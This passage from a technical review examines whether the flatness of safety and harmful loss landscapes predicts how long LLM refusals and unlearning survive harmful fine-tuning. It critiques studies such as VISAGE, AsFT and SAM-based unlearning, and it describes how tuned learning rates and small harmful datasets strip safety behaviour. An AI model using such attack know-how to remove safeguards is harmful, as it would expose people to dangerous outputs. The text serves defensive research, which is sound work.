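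With $D = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, raising $L$ from 1 to 100 raises the gradient descent bound from 100 steps to a million, and Nesterov's from 4 to 44. By this argument, a sharper harmful loss makes a model more durable, the opposite of the usual claim. Rosati and colleagues conclude that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work, and they built a defense that raises curvature instead. They say a subtler kind of flattening, which changes how the singular vectors of successive weight matrices line up, might give some resistance.

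The other quantity in both bounds is $D$, which a developer might try to increase. Rosati and colleagues are pessimistic about this too, because a pretrained model usually starts close to weights that perform well on a new task. Earlier defenses that pushed the weights away by gradient ascent failed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that in unlearning, the distance between the original and unlearned weights measures only the size of the change, while resistance to relearning also depends on which weights changed.

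Both step counts are enough for the attacker to succeed, but the attacker may need fewer steps. If the curvature is 100 in every direction, gradient descent at a rate of 0.01 reaches the bottom in one step, although Nesterov's bound is 44. Nesterov's method is optimal in the sense that some losses with the same $L$ need roughly that many steps, but a given model's harmful loss may not be one of them.

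$L$ is also hard to measure, because it must bound the curvature along the attacker's whole path, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue at release shows only that $L$ is at least that large. The bounds on attack time describe plain or accelerated gradient descent, while most published attacks use AdamW. Rosati and colleagues argue that adaptive optimizers still depend on $L$, but they found that modest increases in curvature could speed up AdamW attacks.

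### One change, two predictions

Flattening the safety loss can also flatten the harmful loss. The two losses have the same curvature bound under Fan and colleagues' simplification, in which the harmful loss is the negative of the forget loss. The distance and convergence arguments then lead to opposite conclusions about attack time.

Suppose training lowers the curvature of both the safety loss and the harmful loss from 100 to 1. Suppose also that the model becomes unsafe when its safety loss rises by 0.5, and that the gradient of the harmful loss has length 1 throughout the attack, so each step has length $\eta$.

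| Curvature of both losses | Safe radius $R$ | Minimum steps at $\eta = 0.02$ | Minimum steps at $\eta = 2/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

At a fixed learning rate, the flatter model lasts ten times as long. If the attacker uses the highest rate that the curvature allows, the flatter model fails first, because its safe radius is ten times larger but the attacker's largest allowed step is a hundred times larger. This assumes that the harmful gradient has the same length in both models. Flatness training also penalizes the gradient of the safety loss, and if the harmful gradient shrank too, the attacker would gain less from a higher rate.

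### Slow directions

A flat harmful loss can also slow an attack simply because a shallow slope produces small updates. Consider one weight $x$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta c$, and so multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta c)^2$. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a later paper from an overlapping team, give the step count for curvature 1. For a general $c$ it becomes

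$$T = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(h_0/\epsilon)}{-2\ln(1-\eta c)} \right\rceil$$

where $h_0$ is the starting loss and $\epsilon$ the target. Cutting the loss a hundredfold takes:

| Curvature | Steps at learning rate 0.1 | Steps at learning rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 22 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the flatter loss takes ten times as long as the sharper one. Raising the rate to 1 for the flatter loss cuts its time to 22 steps, the same as the sharper loss at 0.1. An attacker who sets $\eta = 1/c$ for each loss finishes both in one step.

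When the loss has more than one direction, the sharpest one limits the learning rate. If a second weight with curvature 20 is added to the loss with curvature 0.1, a learning rate of 1 multiplies the error in the sharp direction by 19 at each step, and training diverges. At a learning rate of 0.05, which is $1/L$, the sharp direction finishes in one step and the flat one takes 460. If every curvature is ten times larger, the same rule gives a learning rate ten times smaller, and the flat direction still takes 460 steps. For an attacker who tunes plain gradient descent, the number of steps therefore depends on the ratio between the sharpest and flattest curvatures, not on the overall level of sharpness, provided the attack has to make progress along the flat direction. No commonly used measure of sharpness gives that ratio for the directions an attack needs.

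Attack time also depends on the starting loss. In the formula, at a learning rate of 0.1, a harmful loss ten times higher at release adds 11 steps when the curvature is 1 and 115 when it is 0.1. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues constructed a case in which the order of the training examples changes the starting loss and the recovery time but not the curvature, so sharpness would rank those models as equal.

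They also tested the effect of the learning rate on a real network, a frozen 160-million-weight Pythia model with one trainable matrix on top. They multiplied the features feeding that matrix by a factor $s$. At a fixed learning rate, recovery was faster with larger $s$. Training at rate $\eta$ with factor $s$ is equivalent to training at rate $\eta s^2$ with factor 1, so halving the features slows the attack, and quadrupling the learning rate restores the original run exactly. This equivalence relies on using plain stochastic gradient descent and training only that matrix.

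AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole loss by 0.1 leaves its steps almost unchanged. In the one-weight example, its first step has length $\eta$ at either curvature. Uniform flattening therefore gives little protection against AdamW, even if the attacker doesn't change the learning rate.

The measured step counts don't follow the simple formulas closely. When curvature is low, the quadratic example makes the number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, as does the distance bound under AdamW. But in the attacks on the Llama model's refusals, a learning rate thirty times higher cut the number of steps only about sevenfold. Larger steps may cancel one another more, and checking the model only every ten steps makes the shorter counts less precise.

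### The alignment instability condition

These arguments all apply to an attacker who trains directly on harmful data. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, also damages safety. If harmless updates were random, they would almost never move the weights much along the few directions that matter for refusals. They calculate the expected damage from a random move of length $r$ as $r^2\operatorname{tr}(F)/2n$, which is the average-case sharpness from the previous section with the Fisher information matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian.

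The Fisher matrix averages the outer products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of a particular safety loss, the divergence between the aligned model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers. The theory assumes that the aligned model starts at the exact minimum of this loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $\nabla g$ the Hessian of that loss, and $P$ the projection onto the top $d$ eigenvectors of $F$, which form the sensitive subspace. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

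1. Low-rank sensitivity. The top $d$ eigenvalues are each at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Initial orthogonality. The fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly at right angles to the sensitive subspace, so that $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling. The path nevertheless bends towards the sensitive subspace, so that $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$.

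Springer and colleagues model training as a continuous flow, in which time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small $t$,

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

The first term causes almost no movement into the sensitive subspace (condition 2), but the second term does cause such movement (condition 3), so the movement grows as $t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of this movement, and therefore as $t^4$. This is their quartic law, with a leading term of $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

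An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows this. Let the safety loss be $50x^2$, so that it is sensitive to $x$ but not to $y$, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-y + 0.1xy$. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient has no component along $x$. As training increases $y$, a slope of $0.1y$ appears along $x$, and by time $t$ this slope has moved $x$ by about $0.05t^2$. The safety loss is then about $0.125t^4$, which is 0.125 at $t = 1$ and 2 at $t = 2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to 100 and 200 steps.

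### Where the quartic law applies

Harmful data violates condition 2 because its gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues analyze this case separately and find that the safety loss grows as $t^2$. If the fine-tuning gradient in the two-weight example had a component of 0.5 along $x$, the loss would reach 0.125 at $t = 0.1$, after ten steps instead of 100. Deliberate attacks should therefore follow this faster quadratic law, while the quartic law describes accidental damage.

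Under both laws, a flatter safety loss takes longer to rise by a given amount. Cutting its curvature a hundredfold multiplies that time by ten under the quadratic law, as in the distance bound, and by about 3.2 under the quartic law. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise finds that damage to refusals depends on both the sharpness of the leading Fisher directions and how far fine-tuning moves along them, so two equally sharp models can lose safety at different speeds on the same data.

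The proof of the quartic law has a gap. Springer and colleagues state the result for all times from zero up to some limit, but their lower bound subtracts a remainder that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$. At small $t$, this remainder can exceed the quartic term and make the bound negative. With $\gamma = 1$ and a remainder of $t^3$, for example, the bound is $t^4/8 - t^3$, which is negative until $t = 8$, but the expansion behind it is for small $t$. The remainder is zero if the safety loss is exactly quadratic, as in the two-weight example, but not in general.

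The imperfect orthogonality in condition 2 also contributes a term proportional to $t$, which dominates at the start, so the law holds only over times that are neither too short nor too long. Another correction accounts for rotation of the sensitive subspace during training. It grows as $t^2$, like the drift itself, so the lower bound disappears if the subspace rotates fast enough, although Springer and colleagues describe such corrections as minor.

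### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues measured condition 1 on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell off sharply. However, if each reply supplied one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so its rank would be low for any model. The steep decline among the first 100 eigenvalues is better evidence, though it comes from treating each weight matrix separately. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) independently reports that most of the curvature of the safety loss lies in a low-rank subspace. In its experiments, a damaged model could also regain its refusals after very few updates, regardless of its size and whether it had been trained on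 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

They did not measure the coupling in condition 3 and say the second-order calculation takes a prohibitive amount of compute. It may take less than they suggest, because $v = \nabla g\,g$ is only one Hessian-vector product. When condition 1 holds, $\|F^{1/2}Pv\|^2$ is close to $v^\top F v$, the average squared dot product between $v$ and the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. This average can be estimated without finding the sensitive subspace.

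Their main experiment used an overlap score instead. They fine-tuned the two models on seven datasets and calculated the score, $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, for each block of the network, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' replies from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. It missed one damaging dataset, 100 ordinary instruction examples that other researchers had selected for their similarity to harmful data. Fine-tuning on those examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 on both models, from 1.24 and 1.11. With low-rank adapters, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness.

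The overlap score requires the weights after fine-tuning, so it can't predict how long an untouched model will resist an attack, though it can reveal damage before anyone tests the model's replies. The experiment measured harmfulness only at the end of training. Checking the quartic law would require tracking the refusal loss during training to see whether it rises sixteenfold or fourfold each time the number of steps doubles.

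Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable when their condition holds, and write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Two of their own results are exceptions. The Llama model scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after adapter training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems. These differences are too small to show an improvement, but they don't show damage either. The theory assumes that the model starts at the exact minimum of its safety loss, so training can only make it worse. If the refusal loss still has a slope, harmless fine-tuning could lower that loss.

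Taken together, the arguments give these predictions:

| Argument | Which loss | Fixed learning rate | Learning rate tuned to each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Safety loss | Flatter lasts longer | Can reverse if flattening also lets the attacker take longer steps |
| Convergence rate | Harmful loss | Little effect below $2/L$; training may diverge above it | Sharper lasts longer |
| Slow directions | Harmful loss | Flatter lasts longer under plain gradient descent, with little effect under AdamW | Overall sharpness has no effect; a larger ratio of highest to lowest curvature lasts longer |
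| Alignment instability | Safety loss | Flatter lasts longer | No prediction, since the theory sets no limit on the rate |

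## Sharpness and fine-tuning risk across released models

Theoretical predictions about sharpness and attack time conflict, so the claim that flatter models take longer to break has to rest on measurements of real models. A direct test would measure the sharpness of the safety loss in several released models, attack each one in the same way, and check whether the flatter ones took more steps to break. Four studies do part of this by comparing the landscape around a model's weights with the effects of fine-tuning. However, each fine-tuned for a fixed length and measured the result afterwards, and none reports the number of steps needed to break a model.

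| Study | Quantity measured around the weights | Models | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | VISAGE, from the share of harmful prompts answered | 4 ranked, 2 fine-tuned | 10 to 100 harmful examples, five passes |
| Chen and colleagues | Scores for safety, knowledge, mathematics and coding | 3 mapped, 1 fine-tuned | Harmful requests for ten steps, or ordinary instructions for one pass |
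| *AsFT* | Share of harmful prompts answered, along two chosen directions | 3 mapped, 4 fine-tuned | 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, ten passes |
| *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* | Loss on harmful text | 1 mapped before and after, 3 fine-tuned | Harmless instructions, one pass |

The first three studies measure behaviour. The fourth plots a loss on harmful text, which is closer to the harmful loss than to the refusal loss, so even the loss-landscape half of the test is indirect.

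### The VISAGE ranking

A 2024 study of the safety basin by Peng and colleagues introduced the idea of forecasting a chat model's fine-tuning risk from its safety landscape. They scored four chat models with VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin over random weight changes. With their original weights, the models answered only 0.2% to 2.5% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Their VISAGE scores varied more, at 90.40 for Llama 3 8B, 85.32 for Llama 2 7B, 82.04 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 77.37 for Vicuna 7B v1.5. They proposed that this order also shows how risky each model is to fine-tune.

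They fine-tuned only Llama 2 and Vicuna, training all weights for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of the 520 requests that each model answered afterward.

| Model | VISAGE in this comparison | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

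Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and answered fewer harmful requests at every dataset size, so the score ranked this pair correctly. The margin was small, however, and shrank from 4 points to 1.3 as the data grew. Ten examples were enough to break the safety of both models. Llama 2 also started 2.3 points lower, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly more after 100 examples, by 95.2 points against 94.2. On a subset of 80 requests, the two models differed by four answers after 10 examples and by five after 50, and both answered all 80 after 100.

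Peng and colleagues write that VISAGE measures the rate at which fine-tuning breaks a model, but their comparison reports harm after the fifth epoch, which isn't a rate. They saved the weights after each epoch and plotted Llama 2 moving out of its safety basin during training. Measuring harm after every epoch for both Llama 2 and Vicuna would have shown which model broke first.

One pair of models falls in the predicted order half the time by chance, and even four models would give only six pairs, which are not independent because they share models. Vicuna v1.5 and the Llama 2 chat model were also trained differently after starting from the same pretrained weights. Peng and colleagues mention that the Llama 2 chat model tends to be conservative and may refuse harmless requests. Heavier refusal training could have produced both its higher VISAGE score and its slightly lower harm, even if the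 width of the basin had no effect.

The order of the four models also depends on the system prompt. Peng and colleagues ranked Llama 3 with Llama 2's default prompt because Llama 3, unlike the other three models, had none at release.

| Model | Own default prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
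| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Mistral ranks above Vicuna only when each model uses its own default prompt. With no prompt, or with the same prompt for all four models, Vicuna ranks third. Llama 3 would have ranked third, behind Llama 2 and Mistral, if it had been ranked as its developers released it, with no prompt.

*AsFT* allows a check on the top two places in the VISAGE ranking because it fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 in the same way. It trained each model on 900 news articles to classify and 100 harmful examples, for ten passes in batches of eight (1,250 steps). A moderation model then judged 17.6% of Llama 2's replies to harmful requests unsafe, and 73.6% of Llama 3's. VISAGE ranks Llama 3 first and Llama 2 second, but Llama 3 gave about four times as many unsafe replies. This attack was milder than the one Peng and colleagues used, since it trained low-rank adapters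 on mostly harmless data. The result therefore doesn't refute a claim about purely harmful training, but it does show that the VISAGE order of these two models doesn't hold for every kind of fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning data can matter more than the choice of model. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones and trained for ten passes, both models still answered almost none of the harmful requests. VISAGE depends on the released weights and the prompt, not the training data, so it was the same in both experiments. Peng and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an auditor can't know in advance what a customer will upload. But it also means that a VISAGE score can at best rank models under one fixed attack.

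They also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. They did not fine-tune the larger model, although comparing two Llama 2 models that differ mainly in size would have been cleaner than comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna.

### Typical and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues measured how general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety changed as they moved the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model. When they moved the weights in a random direction, which they treat as the typical case, safety in the Llama and Qwen models held up over the same distance as general knowledge. In the Mistral model, safety failed after a much smaller move, which led them to suggest that Mistral may lose its safety more easily in later training. They did not test this, because their fine-tuning runs for the landscape comparison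 used only the Qwen model.

The paper gives different widths for the basin. The worked examples use 0.003, at which the average safety score is still at least 0.9. The statistical test described in the previous section gives 0.01, and an appendix mentions 0.03. The two larger figures are hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Its safety score keeps its original value under noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and its mathematics and knowledge scores keep theirs up to 0.0015. Its coding score falls more gradually, from 88% to 54% at 0.0045, and reaches zero at 0.006. At the more cautious width of 0.003, the edge of the basin is about 251 from the released weights, rather than 840 at a width of 0.01.

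In the worst direction, the curves for all three models coincide because each model had already collapsed at the first distance plotted. Worst-case sharpness measured this coarsely cannot rank the models. If the first point was as far out as the first one in the table of random moves, 0.0005 per weight, its total distance from the original weights was about 42. The slowest attack on the Llama model in the previous section moved the weights at most 26. Ranking the models would require measurements at total distances well below 1.

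The basin is partly a product of yes-or-no scoring. Chen and colleagues report that when they scored Qwen2.5-7B by its answer probabilities, the landscape became smooth and the flat floor disappeared. They argue that thresholds can't fully explain the basin, because a model's sentences often change inside it while the final answer stays correct. This argument is reasonable for mathematics problems, but it doesn't show that the refusal loss is flat.

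Chen and colleagues also compared six Qwen models of different sizes. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. They conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning, but they base this on their theory, in which a wider basin gives a stronger guarantee, rather than on attacks on the six models.

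### How far the guarantee reaches

Chen and colleagues give two versions of their guarantee for a smoothed model. With noise of size $\sigma$ on each weight and a fine-tuning move of length $d$, the simpler version limits the loss of any score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{fall in average score} \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

Averaging the safety score over random noise in the weights prevents the average from changing abruptly, even where the original model's score changes sharply. With $\sigma = 0.003$, the bound allows the average to fall by 1, the whole range of the score, at a distance of only 0.0075. Chen and colleagues' tighter bound, given in the previous section, is only slightly stronger. If the average safety score starts at 0.9, this bound guarantees an average of about 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, where they draw the edge of their guaranteed region.

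They measured how far several kinds of training moved the weights.

| Training | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 |

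Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every run lies outside the guaranteed region. To guarantee a score of one half at a distance of 0.071, a model would need to score 0.9 under noise of about 0.055 per weight, 18 times the width they use for Qwen. They also state that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but the distilled model, at 359, is beyond their figure of 251.

The distances weaken the case for using the basin's width to predict whether attacks succeed. The harmful run moved the model the shortest distance. Chen and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to open its replies with agreement, after which its refusals collapsed. If the run at this learning rate was enough to cause that, the attack broke safety after covering less than a three-thousandth of the distance to the edge of the typical basin. The long-context version moved about 2,000 times as far as the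 harmful run, in a direction along which safety held.

In their last experiment, they deliberately flattened the loss by adding random noise to the weights at each step while pretraining a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca without noise. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 for a model pretrained the usual way. The flatter model forgot less, which supports the intervention claim for general ability under harmless training. The models had no refusals to begin with, so the experiment did not test whether flattening preserves them. The flatter model also learned the new task at nearly the same speed, which is the result that matters most to an attacker.

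### Width in the harmful direction

*AsFT* also measures the basin's width in the alignment direction and in the harmful one, as the largest change, in relative units, that a model can undergo before it becomes unsafe. The last column of the table gives each model's harmful score after the mixed news and harmful training described above.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
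|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 | 17.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 | 32.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 | 49.2% |

In all three models the basin is at least 13 times wider along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. (The printed definition of the tolerance has its inequality the wrong way round, and would give the largest change at which a model is *unsafe*. The values make sense only with the sign reversed.)

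Qwen 2 was the most harmful of the three models after fine-tuning and Llama 2 the least, whereas width in the harmful direction predicted that Qwen 2 would be the most resistant and Gemma 2 the least. Harm rose with width in the alignment direction, although a wider safety basin is supposed to mean more resistance. Three models are too few to establish that pattern, and the harmful score comes from one fixed run on mixed data. Still, the distance argument recommends measuring width in the attacker's own direction, and that measurement ranked the models incorrectly.

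*AsFT* explains the asymmetry by saying that harmful training moves the weights almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmful and alignment directions averages 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for a random direction (zero means perpendicular). The random figure looks too large. According to a formula that Peng and colleagues cite, two random directions in seven billion dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.00001. By that baseline, the harmful direction is closer to the alignment direction than a random one would be. A value of 0.0085 would suit vectors with about 9,000 entries, so the study may have averaged over small blocks of weights. Either way, nearly every direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so being perpendicular does not make a direction dangerous.

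The study's intervention is more persuasive. During fine-tuning, it penalized weight changes outside the alignment direction. Harmful scores fell from 17.6% to 4.0% for Llama 2 and from 73.6% to 15.2% for Llama 3, with little effect on the news task. Penalizing changes along the alignment direction left the scores high at every penalty strength. But if the alignment direction is a single line, almost any weight change lies outside it, so the first penalty restricts nearly all changes and may have protected the models only by keeping them close to their original weights.

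Finding the harmful direction in *AsFT* again requires running the attack first. Chen and colleagues instead used the gradient of the training loss at the released weights, which takes a single calculation and no training. Other researchers had found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient for Qwen2.5-7B on that code and on a secure version of it, then moved the weights along each gradient. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code gradient, while general knowledge survived equally well along both. The results suggest a way to screen training data, but they come from two datasets on one model, so they don't show whether basin width would rank different models on the same data.

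### A landscape that hardly changed

Fine-tuning can weaken safety while leaving the landscape of one related loss almost as it was. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* plots the loss of Llama 3 8B on 32 harmful examples over a grid of 20 by 20 weight changes, before and after fine-tuning, and does the same for general instructions. At each grid point it estimates the Laplacian, the sum of the curvatures in the two plotted directions. It then compares the two maps:

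$$\text{difference} = \big(1 - |\operatorname{corr}(\nabla^2 L_{\text{before}}, \nabla^2 L_{\text{after}})|\big)\times 100\%$$

The harmful-text landscape differed by 1.46% and the general one by 20.37%. In a second comparison in the appendix, on a Llama 3 8B model trained with low-rank adapters, the harmful-text landscape differed by 12.79% and the general one by 71.98%. The harmful-text landscape changed less both times, but the size of its change evidently depends on how the fine-tuning was done.

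Safety did weaken in the same study. One pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, takes about 117 steps at the study's batch size. The table shows the resulting harm alongside another measure of preservation, the correlation between the losses on individual harmful examples before and after training.

| Model and method | Correlation | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
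|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapters | 0.995 | 1.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adapters | 0.994 | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, adapters | 0.992 | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.990 | 1.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 0.852 | 0.0% | 52.0% |

For Llama 3.1, switching the training method changed the correlation by 0.005 and the share of harmful replies by 16.5 percentage points. The November 2025 preprint of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* also lists Mistral and Gemma 2, with lower correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. The table in the published version of April 2026 omits them and adds the runs that trained all the weights.

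The study concludes that fine-tuning suppresses safety behaviour without erasing it. Its repair results support this, since small, curvature-guided updates to the adapters cut the rate of harmful replies from the three adapter-trained models to 3.0%, 1.5% and 0%. If fine-tuning had erased the refusals, restoring them should have taken larger updates.

A less interesting explanation is possible, because both measures miss most of what could go wrong. If fine-tuning doubled the curvature everywhere, the two maps would still correlate perfectly and the reported difference would be zero. A landscape that is nearly unchanged by these measures could therefore still have changed in sharpness. The Laplacian also doesn't depend on the height or slope of the loss, so it wouldn't detect a new downhill slope towards harmful answers. The correlation between examples would stay at 1 if every loss fell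 by the same amount, and the average loss on harmful text did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09.

The loss on harmful text also does not follow behaviour closely. When the study tried to repair Llama 3.1 with GradDiff, an unlearning method, the loss on harmful text rose to 44.0 in one setting, the highest of any method compared, but 22.0% of the model's replies were still harmful. The study's own method raised the loss least and reduced harmful replies far more than GradDiff did.

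If the landscape really is preserved, sharpness is a poor measure of damage, since the safe model and the damaged one look alike. That would be little evidence about whether sharpness predicts resistance to harmful fine-tuning, because testing this requires comparing different released models, and the study reports the landscape difference only for Llama 3.

It reports VISAGE scores for four versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each fine-tuned on Dolly. Vaccine and SaLoRA are earlier defenses against the loss of safety in fine-tuning.

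| Version | VISAGE | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter training | 21.1 | 24.7% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Curvature-guided repair | 56.1 | 1.5% |

The two columns rank the versions identically, but both were measured after fine-tuning had finished. A model that already answers harmful requests loses VISAGE points at its unperturbed weights as well as at the perturbed weights around them. Testing whether VISAGE predicts resistance would require the missing second round of fine-tuning on all four versions, with a count of how many steps each one resisted.

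## Unlearning methods trained for flatness, and their retests

Released models differ in much besides sharpness, so comparing them cannot show whether flattening a safety loss makes a model resist attacks for longer. Unlearning allows a cleaner test, because a developer can run one method with and without a flatness term, then attack both resulting models in the same way. Fan and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that flatness training slowed relearning. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues ran longer attacks on a similar pair of models and found almost no difference.

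### Unlearning against a worst-case weight change

Fan and colleagues set up unlearning as a contest. The developer chooses the weights $\theta$, and an attacker then shifts them by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$ to raise the forget loss as far as possible:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta) \Big]$$

Only the forget loss has to withstand the shift, because the retain loss is computed at the unshifted weights. Adversarial training, a standard defense for image classifiers, has the same form, but there the attacker changes the model's input instead of its weights.

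The method finds the shift with SAM's one-step approximation. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on a batch of text to be forgotten.
2. Shift the weights a distance $\rho$ up that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss again at the shifted weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights.
5. Update the original weights using the gradients from steps 3 and 4.

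Each update takes three gradient passes, where plain unlearning takes two. To see what the extra pass does, Fan and colleagues expand the forget loss at the shifted weights to first order in $\rho$:

$$\ell_f^{\text{SAM}}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

SAM therefore acts approximately like a penalty on the length of the gradient. The gradient of this penalized loss is $\nabla\ell_f + \rho Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v$ is the unit vector along its gradient. The gradient in step 3 matches it to first order, so SAM responds to curvature without computing second derivatives.

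The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}yx^2$, with weights $x$ and $y$, shows the effect, because $y$ sets the curvature along $x$. At $x = 0.001$ and $y = 100$, the ordinary gradient with respect to $y$ is 0.0000005, so training would barely change the curvature. With a radius of 0.01, SAM shifts $x$ to 0.011 before it computes the gradient. This raises the gradient with respect to $y$ to 0.00006, making the push towards lower curvature about 120 times stronger.

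Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives $Hv$ towards zero. The equations don't guarantee this. Where training settles, the gradients of the whole objective cancel:

$$\nabla\ell_f + \rho Hv + \lambda\nabla\ell_r = 0$$

$Hv$ is zero there only if the forget and retain gradients cancel exactly. The retain loss can keep the weights at a point where the forget loss is still curved, so flatness has to be measured.

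### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

Fan and colleagues also tried four alternatives to SAM.

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The forget loss becomes its average under Gaussian noise in the weights, estimated from three draws |
| Gradient penalty | Training adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$ to the forget loss |
| Curvature regularization | Training adds $\gamma\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$, the change in the gradient over a short step $\mu$ |
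| Weight averaging | The final model averages the weights saved every five steps from step 100 onwards |

These variants encourage flatness in different ways. Randomized smoothing lowers average-case sharpness, while SAM targets the worst case. The gradient penalty reduces the slope and affects curvature only indirectly. Weight averaging relies on the tendency of averaged weights to lie in flatter regions, with no explicit flatness term. On the WMDP task, unlearning runs for only 125 steps, so the average covers at most six sets of weights.

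The noise in randomized smoothing can be far larger than SAM's shift. The search for the best setting covered 0.001 to 0.1 for both methods. If that range refers to the noise on each weight, even the smallest setting moves a seven-billion-weight model a distance of about 84, more than 8,000 times SAM's chosen radius of 0.01.

### Results on WMDP and MUSE

For the hazardous-knowledge test, Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity texts from Zephyr-7B and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The attacker then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 random samples of the biosecurity texts. The published figures are averages over five random draws, without any measure of spread. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-bio, where a lower score means the unlearning held up better. The second column gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

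| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| Gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
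| Weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

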